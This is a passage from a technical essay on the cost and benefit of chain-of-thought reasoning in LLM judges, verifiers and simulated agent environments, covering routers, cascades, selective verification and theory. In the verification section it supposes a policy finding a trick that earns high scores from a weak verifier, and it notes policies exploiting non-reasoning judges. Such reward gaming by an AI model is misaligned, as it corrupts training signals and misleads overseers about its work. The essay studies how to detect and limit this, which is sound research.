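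Reasoning adds far more time than that, because a model can process many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time. If it reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 50, it needs 12 seconds to read the trajectory and another 20 to reason. If the input were a short question instead of a trajectory, reasoning would take nearly all the time.

Subramanian assumes that GPT-5.6 costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those rates, reading the trajectory costs 12 cents and writing the reasoning costs 1.2 cents, so leaving out the reasoning would save less than a tenth of the total cost.

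A world model can process more input tokens than reasoning tokens, because every call includes the history so far. Twelve calls with an average history of 30,000 tokens process 360,000 input tokens, 30 times the number of reasoning tokens in the example. Servers can avoid most of this repeated work by keeping the processed history in memory, so that each call processes only the new text. Reasoning then accounts for most of the delay again.

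### Measured times and prices

Subramanian timed two models with 4 billion parameters on the same laptop. Qwen3.5-4B, which reasoned before each verdict, took a median of 117 seconds per judgement, while Kev-4B, a decision model, took 0.70 seconds. On JudgeBench's pairs of answers, Qwen3.5-4B was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a single request to Kev-4B.

Other jobs were using the laptop's graphics processor, so this was not a controlled benchmark. The reasoning judge wrote a median of 3,319 tokens, which implies a speed of only about 28 tokens per second. GPT-5.6, running on its provider's hardware, took a median of 2.7 seconds with reasoning.

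GPT-5.6 also seems to have reasoned much more briefly. Reasoning raised its price per 1,000 judgements from $3.29 to $6.76 on JudgeBench and from $1.00 to $1.80 on LLMBar, the test of instruction-following. At $12 per million output tokens, that is about 290 extra tokens per judgement on JudgeBench and 67 on LLMBar. The cost of a judge that reasons can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more between models. Other methods can also save less when a model already writes less on easier comparisons.

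### Routing each case before judging it

A router decides whether a case needs reasoning before any judge has looked at it. Zhang and colleagues, who compared Qwen3 judges in their two modes, built one called RACER. It receives a numerical summary of the question and the two answers, produced by an embedding model, and chooses a mode $a$, where 1 means reasoning and 0 means a direct verdict. The basic version learns a routing policy $\pi$ that solves

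$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(z,a,l)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C$$

Here $z$ is the case and $l$ is the correct label. The reward $r$ is 1 if the chosen mode gives the right verdict, and $c$ is the number of tokens the mode uses, as a multiple of what a direct verdict uses. A budget of $C=2$ allows twice as many tokens on average as judging every case directly.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost. Reasoning is then worthwhile for a case when

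$$r_1 - r_0 > \lambda\,(c_1 - c_0)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the expected accuracies with and without reasoning. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02. In Zhang and colleagues' general training data, reasoning used 11.2 times as many tokens as a direct verdict, so it would have to raise the chance of a correct verdict by 20 percentage points. In their safety data it used 3.4 times as many, and a gain of 5 points would be enough.

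A router tuned to meet a compute budget on one kind of data can exceed it on another. On the safety cases, reasoning takes 3.4 times as much compute as a direct verdict, so sending 42% of them to reasoning meets a budget of about 2.0 direct verdicts per case (1 + 0.42 × 2.4). On a dataset where reasoning takes 4.7 times as much compute as a direct verdict, the same routing rate uses 2.55, over a quarter more than the budget.

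RACER prepares for this by training on a pessimistic version of its data. It considers every reweighting of the training examples within a set statistical distance (the KL divergence) of the original, and plans for the lowest accuracy and the highest cost among them. In practice, each training step has four parts:

1. The router chooses a mode for every case in a batch, and the algorithm records whether each verdict was right and what it cost.
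2. For accuracy, each case gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-r_i/\tau)$, so wrong verdicts count for more.
3. For cost, each case gets a weight proportional to $\exp(c_i/\tau)$, so expensive cases count for more.
4. The algorithm updates the router using the weighted accuracy and cost, then adjusts $\lambda$.

The constant $\tau$ controls how pessimistic the weights are. A wrong verdict counts 7.4 times as much as a correct one at $\tau = 0.5$, and 2.7 times as much at $\tau = 1$. Another term in the objective keeps the choices slightly random during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a single best router, but the proof assumes that the set of possible routers is convex, and the router in their main experiments is a neural network.

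On data like its training data, RACER matched and often exceeded the accuracy of always reasoning, while using about half the compute. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on three benchmarks it had not trained on, with a budget of 4. Its accuracy was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% with judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The best competing router scored 0.6 to 1.1 points lower with each judge. Some of that lead may come from using more of the budget, since RACER used 3.9 with the largest judge and its closest competitor used 3.4.

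When the new data took less compute to judge than the training data, every version stayed within budget, and pessimism about accuracy gave the best results. When the new data took more, pessimism about compute kept the router within budget but lowered accuracy. Too much of it makes the router avoid reasoning even where the budget would allow it.

Reweighting also can't prepare a router for kinds of cases missing from its training data. RACER learned from pairs of answers, so its training data contain nothing like a 200-step agent trajectory or a simulated terminal. Its experiments cover only judges, though a router could save the most time in world models, where it could let the model reason about a test run but not about a command that prints a version number.

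### Passing uncertain cases to a slower judge

In a *cascade*, a fast judge first gives a verdict on every case, and a slower one takes over when the fast judge's confidence is below a threshold. Subramanian tested cascades that ended with Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before its verdict. Subramanian used 30% of the prompts to find the lowest threshold at which the cascade's accuracy came within a point of Opus's, then kept that threshold for the other 70%.

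| Benchmark | Fast judge | Fast judge alone | Sent to Opus | Cascade | Opus alone | Cost relative to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | pplx-decider 1.2 | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 21% |
| LLMBar | Jev 1.14 | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 15% |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 83% |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 43% |
| JudgeBench | Jev 1.14 | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 62% |
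| RewardBench 2 | Jev 1.14 | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 2% |

The first row is the most impressive, but it depends on very few cases. The fast judge was already at 90.0%, and sending a random 17% of cases to Opus would have given 90.3%. With about 290 test cases, using confidence to choose which ones to send gained roughly four correct verdicts over random selection. The JudgeBench result for the same judge is stronger evidence because the cascade beat random selection by 4.8 points, or about 12 verdicts, though it still scored below Opus.

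A weak fast judge saves little. Kev-4B had to hand off 80% of the LLMBar cases, partly because it made more mistakes and partly because its confidence was a less reliable guide to which verdicts were wrong. The chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B, depending on the benchmark, and 0.71 to 0.90 for the two stronger judges.

The last row shows a different failure. The sample used to set the threshold suggested that Jev could judge RewardBench 2 without Opus, so the cascade never called Opus and scored 8.5 points below it. Subramanian concludes that setting the threshold requires a few hundred labelled cases from the target data. An agent's attempts change during training, so even a well-chosen threshold could go out of date.

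Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had less success with a method that scored each answer eight times with a small model and called a larger one when the scores varied widely. The variation predicted errors poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60. A version that used its extra calls on the most variable answers reached 74.9% on RewardBench 2 at 1.6 times the cost of their baseline. Simply averaging the small model's eight scores gave 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost.

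### Working out the answer once

All the attempts in a GRPO group or a best-of-N selection answer the same prompt, yet a reasoning judge may work out the solution again for each one. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 reason once per prompt and write a short reference answer. A decision model then checked whether each attempt's final answer agreed with it. For $N$ attempts, the two approaches cost

$$\text{one reference: } C_{\text{ref}} + N c_{\text{fast}}, \qquad \text{reasoning every time: } N c_{\text{reason}}$$

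With 16 attempts per prompt, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost $0.0051, while 16 judgements by GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $0.0827. Judging all 16 attempts with Jev and a reference therefore cost about as much as one reasoning judgement. On mathematics, science and general academic questions, Jev's top-ranked attempt was correct for 90.8% of prompts, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6. When Jev used a checklist instead of a reference, it averaged about 73% on the same subjects.

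The saving depends on the number of attempts. On JudgeBench, which has only two answers per question, using a reference with Kev-4B cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgements, about a third less than GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

This method still uses a chain of thought, but only in a step that runs once. SWE-World's judge also works from a reference, but it gained 13 points from its own reasoning. Comparing two patches is much harder than checking whether two numbers match, so a reference may replace less of the reasoning for agents than for mathematics.

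References work badly when a task has many good answers. On RewardBench 2's questions about following precise instructions, Kev-4B's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. JudgeBench's programming questions were also difficult for Kev-4B with a reference, which scored 79% compared with 98% for Opus. A wrong reference is worse in training than an occasional wrong verdict, because it penalises every correct attempt in the group and rewards any attempt that makes the same mistake.

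### Many cheap judgements instead of a long one

Another option is to ask for several short verdicts and average them. Lail and Markham did this on RewardBench 2, using scores from 1 to 10. They turned reasoning off, but the prompt still asked for a short explanation before each score. Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. The eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once.

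Smaller models made this much cheaper. With a sentence added to the prompt on what to look for in that type of question, GPT-5.4 mini reached the same 81.5% at 1.2 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 judgement per answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost. Using three scores instead of eight kept most of the gain.

Much of the improvement may come from breaking ties. A tie for first place counted as an error, and averaging reduced GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. That drop of 15.9 points is larger than the 9.8-point rise in accuracy. A finer scale might also have reduced ties. Lail and Markham didn't test whether eight short judgements beat one with long reasoning.

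When the aim is to find one good answer, developers can also spend the money on more attempts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared written verification with a simple majority vote among solutions. If a model writes $S$ solutions and $V$ checks of each, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

$$C(S,V) = S(1+\lambda V)$$

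In the main test, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks used as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, verification needed eight times as much compute to match the majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Verification helped more on the hardest problems. As the compute budget grew, the best number of solutions rose faster than the best number of checks, with a fitted exponent 1.5 to 2 times as large.

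Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to score solutions without generating any text. They then took a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give 12, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and one gives 15, with a score of 0.9. Choosing the highest-scoring solution would select 15, while the weighted vote selects 12 by 1.7 to 0.9. This protects against a single wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly.

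On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with 32 solutions per problem, choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, a majority vote 66.6% and the weighted vote 68.8%. Scoring added only 2% to the compute. Montgomery and colleagues also compared this approach with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons. Fast scoring combined with voting was more accurate, by up to 15.3 points, for any time budget under 22.5 minutes per problem. With more time, extra solutions stopped helping and Heimdall was more accurate.

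The fast verifier scored 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check each one twice. Reasoning explains only part of that gap, because Heimdall is also about 21 times larger. Checking each solution once took Heimdall 76 times as much arithmetic, and most of that difference comes from model size. Reasoning explains more of the difference in time, because the fast verifier generates no text.

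These results apply only partly to agents. Voting requires answers that a program can match, and two correct patches are rarely identical. In reinforcement learning, the judge has to score every attempt, so it must do more than pick a good final answer. Agent attempts are long compared with verdicts. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens and a check takes 1,000, $\lambda$ is 0.02, and even 32 checks add only 64% to the generated tokens. Written verification is therefore more worthwhile for long agent tasks than for mathematics, provided that the server processes the trajectory once and reuses that computation for every check.

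Developers can also save compute by having judges that score partial solutions check less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how much of a solution the model wrote between checks. Less frequent checking generally became more competitive as the compute budget grew, because a strong model can write longer correct passages without help, and the saved compute can be used to explore more solutions.

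### Weak and strong verification

The methods above accept the fast judge's verdict whenever its confidence seems high, without checking whether that confidence is still justified. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) add that check in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They call the fast judge the *weak* verifier and the slower alternative, such as human review or real execution, the *strong* verifier. For an agent, the weak verifier might be a judge that answers directly, and the strong one a full test suite.

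If the weak verifier's score $w$ is a calibrated probability of success, the best policy has two thresholds. It rejects below the lower one, accepts above the upper one and calls the strong verifier in between. In each case it takes the cheapest of the three actions. Calling the strong verifier costs 1, and the expected costs of the other two are

$$\text{accepting} = \frac{\lambda_1(1-w)}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{rejecting} = \frac{\lambda_2 w}{\alpha_1}$$

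The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the penalties for accepting a failure and rejecting a success, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the shares of failures and successes. If half the attempts succeed and both penalties are 2, the loss is $4(1-w)$ for accepting and $4w$ for rejecting. The best policy is then to accept when $w$ is above 0.75, reject when it is below 0.25, and check everything else.

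Even a calibrated weak verifier saves compute only if many of its scores are near 0 or 1, because the strong verifier has to check the rest. Reasoning tends to push a judge's scores towards these extremes, which reduces the number of checks. This is safe only if the extreme scores are right, because the strong verifier would never check a chain of thought that ends in a confident mistake.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, doesn't assume calibration. It adjusts its thresholds as it works, and it sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier as well. When a check finds a failure, the upper threshold $\tau_A$ changes to

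$$\tau_A + \eta\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{w > \tau_A\} - \alpha}{q}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ is the share of failures that the developer is willing to accept, and $q$ is the probability that the algorithm would check this case. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{w > \tau_A\}$ is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a failure above the threshold raises it by $0.85\eta/q$, and one below lowers it by $0.15\eta/q$. The two balance when 15% of failures score above the threshold. Dividing by $q$ makes up for the confident cases that the algorithm left unchecked. A matching rule for the lower threshold limits the share of successes that the algorithm rejects.

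In a Sudoku test, the strong verifier could check each digit a model proposed. Checking every digit this way solved 44.2% of puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer, while the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. On those problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when the strong verifier checked everything.

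The algorithm's error limits hold for any sequence of cases, including one that changes in response to earlier verdicts. But the limits are loose for short runs. With 1,000 failures and random checks on 10% of confident cases, one term in the bound alone allows about 30 percentage points more error than the target (at 95% confidence). The measured error rates stayed much closer to the target of 15%. The limits are averages over all cases, so the algorithm could meet them while accepting few failures on easy tasks and many on hard ones. And if the strong verifier is itself a reasoning judge, the algorithm only limits disagreement with that judge and doesn't detect the judge's mistakes.

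Kiyani and colleagues didn't use the algorithm to train a policy, but its random checks address a weakness of fixed thresholds. Suppose a policy discovers a trick that gets a score of 0.99 from the weak verifier. A cascade with fixed thresholds would accept it every time. With random checks, the algorithm would find some of these failures and raise the threshold until the trick no longer passed automatically. The policy could learn from the trick until the threshold caught up. After that, the trick would no longer corrupt the reward, but the developer would have to pay to check legitimate attempts with similar scores too.

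## Why the benefit differs between tasks

Reasoning helps most when an answer depends on a series of small steps, all the facts are available, and the model can do each step. It adds little when a crucial fact is missing, when the answer is obvious, or when the model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts writing. Reasoning may also improve a simulated environment without helping the agent, because agents can recover from many small errors in the simulation. SWE-World gives this last explanation for the contrast it reports, but its results don't test it.

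### Agents can recover from a false log

According to Sun and colleagues, an agent can recover from a false error message, but one misread test can flip the reward. To accept a correct patch, the judge has to predict that every test passes, and the average task in their GitHub collection has 44 tests. If a judge predicted each result with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would accept a correct patch only 64% of the time ($0.99^{44}$). With 99.9% accuracy, it would do so 96% of the time. Tests in one project tend to pass or fail together, so the real effect is weaker, but small improvements in accuracy per test can still make the verdict much more accurate.

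The agent can tolerate some prediction errors, but they still reduce the number of issues it resolves. It resolved 68.4% of issues with real outputs, 59.4% when the general-purpose model GLM-4.7 predicted the outputs, and 56.2% when MiniMax-M2.1 did.

Nor does tolerance explain by itself why reasoning added so little. Suppose an agent needs $n$ predicted outputs, and each has a probability $q$ of containing an error from which the agent can't recover. Then

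$$\frac{\text{resolve rate with predictions}}{\text{resolve rate with real outputs}} = (1-q)^n$$

For the direct-answer world model, this ratio was 0.81. If reasoning had halved $q$, the ratio would have risen to about $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$ and the resolve rate to about 61%, but the resolve rate with reasoning was only 56.0%. An agent that tolerates more errors has a smaller $q$, but the calculation is the same because halving all errors also halves the harmful ones. So reasoning either corrected few predictions or mostly corrected harmless details. The test could have missed a moderate effect, since cutting harmful errors by a quarter would have raised the resolve rate by only about three points.

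Tolerance may still help explain why removing reasoning did more harm in DreamGym, where agents had no real files to check.

### Limited work per token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A longer input gives the network more to process in parallel but doesn't add consecutive steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass through the layers can start from it.

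In a shell game with five cups, for example, each swap is simple, but the ball's final position depends on every swap in order. A player who writes down the arrangement after each swap has to work out only one swap at a time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a transformer can compute with different numbers of written steps. The paper uses complexity classes, which are sets of problems that a computer can solve with a given amount of some resource. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a depth that stays fixed however long the input is. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$.

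| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Includes tracking any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state by a fixed rule. The shell game is an example, with one state for each arrangement of the cups.

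*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for networks that store each number with a fixed number of bits. With $T$ written steps, such a network can compute anything a circuit with $T$ logic gates can, provided the network's internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length.

They also trained transformers of different depths on four tasks. Modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder, can be done in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The other tasks were combining permutations (as in the shell game), repeated squaring, and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these three, the networks needed great depth or failed without written steps, but succeeded with them once they had more than a small number of layers.

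The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- **An unproved separation.** Written steps add power only if TC⁰ is smaller than the larger classes. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open in August 2026.
- **An idealised network.** Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a simplified form of attention and a modified normalisation step. Their numerical precision also grows slowly with the length of the text.
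- **Ideal weights.** The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.
- **Unlimited length.** A network with enough layers can solve any of these problems up to some fixed length.

The last assumption matters in practice. In the shell game, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and 10 for 1,024, so a model with dozens of layers might track a long game without writing out any steps. No similar shortcut is known for logic circuits in general, where each gate may need the output of an earlier one. Running an arbitrary program is more like evaluating such a circuit than tracking swaps.

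Some questions about code also have this structure. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do directly for inputs of every size. A judge has to solve the same kind of problem to decide whether a changed function can affect a test through a long chain of other functions.

Models also fail at tasks that, according to the theory, they can do directly. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) tested 11 models on adding five four-digit numbers, such as 1,204 + 3,377 + 2,950 + 4,118 + 1,026. In one condition, the model had to answer immediately. In the other, the prompt contained the partial sums (4,581, 7,531 and 11,649), so the model only had to add the last number. The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models.

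| Parameters | Immediate answer | With partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| 7 billion | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| 14 billion | 0.9% | 95.2% |

Fixed-depth circuits can add five numbers, so the low scores reflect what these models had learned rather than a limit of the architecture. The experiment shows that correct intermediate steps help, but the researchers wrote those steps. A model that had to produce its own partial sums would sometimes get them wrong.

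Chain-of-thought reasoning generally helps most in mathematics and logic, which fits the idea that written steps add computation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined published comparisons with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in those two subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first unless the question or response contained an equals sign. Those models are now old, but the best-of-16 results for GPT-5.6 show a similar pattern, with far larger gains in mathematics and graduate-level science than in broad academic knowledge.

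The 2024 study also found that models working through symbolic problems in text did worse than dedicated solvers. For code, the equivalent of using a solver is running the program, which a written trace can only approximate.

A model can do the extra computation without producing readable text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that run the same layers repeatedly and keep the intermediate results as internal numbers. If serial computation is the main reason reasoning helps, such a network should gain some of the same benefit without writing out any reasoning before its answer.

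### A log can contain its own working

Intermediate results can also be part of the answer. The short loop in the discussion of program tracing prints only its final value, 9. If it printed `x` on every pass, the log would be 10, 5, 18, 9, and a model predicting that log directly would write the intermediate values before the final one. SWE-World's world model predicts the printed output first, then any error messages, and finally the exit code. Its direct-answer version can therefore use the predicted log to work out the exit code, so separate reasoning may add less.

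SWE-World's judge is a test of this idea, because even its direct-answer version writes a test report before its verdict. That version was still only 57.8% accurate, so writing text before a verdict is not enough.

The content of the report probably explains why. The judge is prompted for a concise description of which tests pass or fail, and the report lists these conclusions without the steps that lead to them. Before the judge can write that the test for 29 February 1900 passes, it has to work out what the patched function returns for that date. Writing the report therefore gives the judge little help with the first test result, although an early result may help with later ones.

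The same distinction applies to logs. If a program runs for a minute without printing anything and then prints `FAILED`, a world model has no intermediate results to build on. Reasoning should therefore help more with silent programs than with ones that print their progress, but Sun and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds separately.

### Facts missing from the input

Let $X$ be everything available to the model, including what it learned in training, $C$ its chain of thought and $Y$ the true answer. The model writes $C$ from $X$ alone, so

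$$I(Y; C \mid X) = 0$$

So the chain contains no information about the answer beyond what was already in $X$. Reasoning can bring a prediction closer to the best one possible with the available facts, but it can't improve on that. This is why it can't supply live search results or random process numbers.

Missing facts may affect SWE-World's two tasks differently. Suppose the agent's patch calls a function in an unchanged file that neither the world model nor the judge receives. The world model may need to predict the exact error message the function produces. The judge can often decide without seeing the function, because a patch that does the same thing as the reference should pass regardless of what the function contains.

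If missing facts explain the difference, giving the world model more of the project's files should increase its benefit from reasoning, and removing the reference patch should reduce the judge's benefit. Sun and colleagues tested neither. Missing facts also can't explain differences between tasks in which the model has everything it needs, as in most reading tests.

### Questions that are easy either way

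Reasoning changes accuracy only where the two modes give different answers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{errors corrected} - \text{errors introduced}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

A model that is already right 97.5% of the time can gain at most 2.5 percentage points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides the counts needed to separate this limit from other reasons the benefit differs. Ku tested two models with thinking on and off on 1,037 questions from ten past LSATs, the admission test for American law schools. Because the scores in the table are rounded, the changes shown may differ slightly from the differences between them.

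| Model | Section | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 94.0% | 97.9% | +3.9 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reading comprehension | 97.5% | 97.8% | +0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 95.3% | 99.1% | +3.8 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Reading comprehension | 95.8% | 98.5% | +2.7 | 12 | 1 |

Thinking helped Claude more in logical reasoning than in reading comprehension, although both sections supply the necessary facts in the text. Missing information therefore can't explain the difference, and Claude's high starting score in reading comprehension explains only part of it. Without thinking, Claude made about 38 errors in logical reasoning and 10 in reading comprehension. With thinking, it made 25 fewer errors in logical reasoning but only 1 fewer in reading comprehension. This suggests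 that logical reasoning depends more on written steps.

The contrast is much weaker for GPT-5. Thinking removed 24 of its 30 errors in logical reasoning and 11 of its 17 in reading comprehension, so the difference between the sections may depend on the model as well as the type of question. The measured gains may also understate the benefit of reasoning for both models. Ku's basic prompt asked for the answer without limiting the reply, so if the runs without thinking used that prompt, the models could still have reasoned in their visible text.

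Some of a world model's predictions are also easy because its input may already contain much of the output. A coding agent often starts by running a script that reproduces the bug, and the bug report may quote the resulting error. SWE-World prompts the world model to consult the report and the written analysis for such commands. The world model can then copy most of the output without reasoning first, so reasoning has little left to correct. But easy cases can't be the whole explanation, because the world model's errors still lower the agent's performance by 13 points.

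### What training and size change

Training can replace reasoning when the same kind of problem keeps coming up. Hanna and Corrado analyse an agent that can either act or take a "thought action", which changes its internal state but not its environment. In a given situation $s$, training makes the agent think first only if

$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > \max_a q(s, \tau, a)$$

where $\tau$ is the agent's current internal state and $\tau'$ its state after thinking. The left side is the reward it can expect if it thinks first, reduced by a factor $\gamma$ for the delay. The right side is the reward it can expect from the best immediate action. Thinking is therefore useful only if it leads the agent to a better way of acting that it has already learned.

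They also prove that an optimal agent never thinks, because it already knows the best action and thinking would only delay the reward. In their example, an agent has to walk along a row of ten cells to reach a goal. After one round of training, it thinks first and then walks in the right direction. After four rounds, it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it no longer thinks.

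If this account is right, training on a fixed task should narrow the gap between direct answers and reasoning. In the chat experiment by Liu and colleagues, trained judges that did not reason came close to the reasoning judges on a fixed test, though policies later exploited the non-reasoning judges. Small world models that answer directly can also be almost perfect in simple text games.

But the proof assumes that the agent can learn any rule for choosing actions. A network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to carry out a long computation, no matter how much training it receives. More examples should therefore help a world model that answers directly with short programs and familiar patterns, but much less with programs longer than any in its training data.

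The benefit of reasoning doesn't always shrink as models get larger. In the addition test, the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest direct accuracy of the four Qwen2.5 models but almost the highest accuracy with partial sums.

Small models can also gain little from the reasoning they write. Ku tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. They scored 56.7% and 63.2% on the ten past tests, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.7%. In one example, the smaller model reasoned that the argument depended on an irrelevant assumption about when playing cards became available, and chose the wrong answer.

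### Reasoning that follows the decision

A chain of thought can look like the source of an answer without affecting it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on requests that a model could either answer or refuse. They trained a simple classifier on four models' internal activations at the first token of the chain of thought to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, measured separately for harmful and harmless requests. The first token's text predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations.

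Ri and colleagues then cut chains of thought off at different points and sampled several answers from each point. They measured disagreement as $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 when answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the chain.

Each model also responded to every request 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with it off. The majority decision was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests. Thinking did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, three models tended to answer more requests of both kinds, while the fourth tended to refuse more.

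Many chains contained what looked like a change of mind, where one sentence supported refusing and a later one supported answering. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the final response. The rest usually moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

These results are about a model deciding whether to refuse a request, not judging another model's answer, but they are consistent with the small gains from reasoning in safety judging. The fact that refusal can be predicted early doesn't prove that reasoning is useless, because some requests are obvious from the start. The classifier may also pick up features of the request that usually lead to refusal, even if the model has not settled on a response.

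*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations predicted its final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. One token before, the score was 0.857. A good prediction at that point may only mean that the model is about to write the answer. Ri and colleagues' classifier worked long before the final response, so this doesn't directly undermine their result, but their comparison of thinking on and off is stronger evidence than the classifier.

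On harder questions, the model often changes its answer early in its reasoning and then keeps reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the last change in the predicted answer. The text before that change may still have been very important to the answer. Much of the text after it may be unnecessary, but a developer can't tell during the chain whether another change is coming.

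Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, connect this question to training. They cut off a model's chain after each token and measured the probability $p_k$ that it would give the same final answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

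where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probabilities differ. A score near 0 means that the chain hardly changed the answer's probability. A second measure, *sufficiency*, checks whether another model reaches the same answer from the chain alone as it does with the question included.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They then trained the model again without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained with reasoning was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained without it. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

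Reasoning can help with tasks like those in the first group, but reinforcement learning alone had not taught the model to reason usefully about them. The team chose eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had almost no effect. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of good reasoning with the final answers left out. Average accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

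The same could be true of SWE-World's world model if it learned from poor derivations. Sun and colleagues could check this by cutting off the model's chain of thought at several points and recording whether the predicted exit code changes.

### Separating error tolerance from serial computation

The table sets out the gain from reasoning that each explanation leads one to expect.

| Explanation | Mathematics and code verdicts | Preference and safety verdicts | Verdicts on agents | Simulated replies |
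|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | Fully visible in accuracy | Fully visible in accuracy | Fully visible in accuracy | Partly hidden when the agent can check |
| Serial computation | Large | Usually small | Large if the judge must trace code | Large for long, silent programs |
| Missing information | Rarely a limit | A limit if the standard is unstated | A limit if the record omits the deciding fact | A limit for live, random or unseen content |
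| Easy cases | Small for strong judges | Small when one answer is clearly better | Small when an error gives the result away | Small for routine commands |
| Training and size | Smaller after training on similar problems | Smaller after training on the same standard | Smaller with many labelled attempts | Smaller in simple, familiar environments |
| Reasoning after the decision | Less likely on hard problems | Likely on safety | Untested | Untested |

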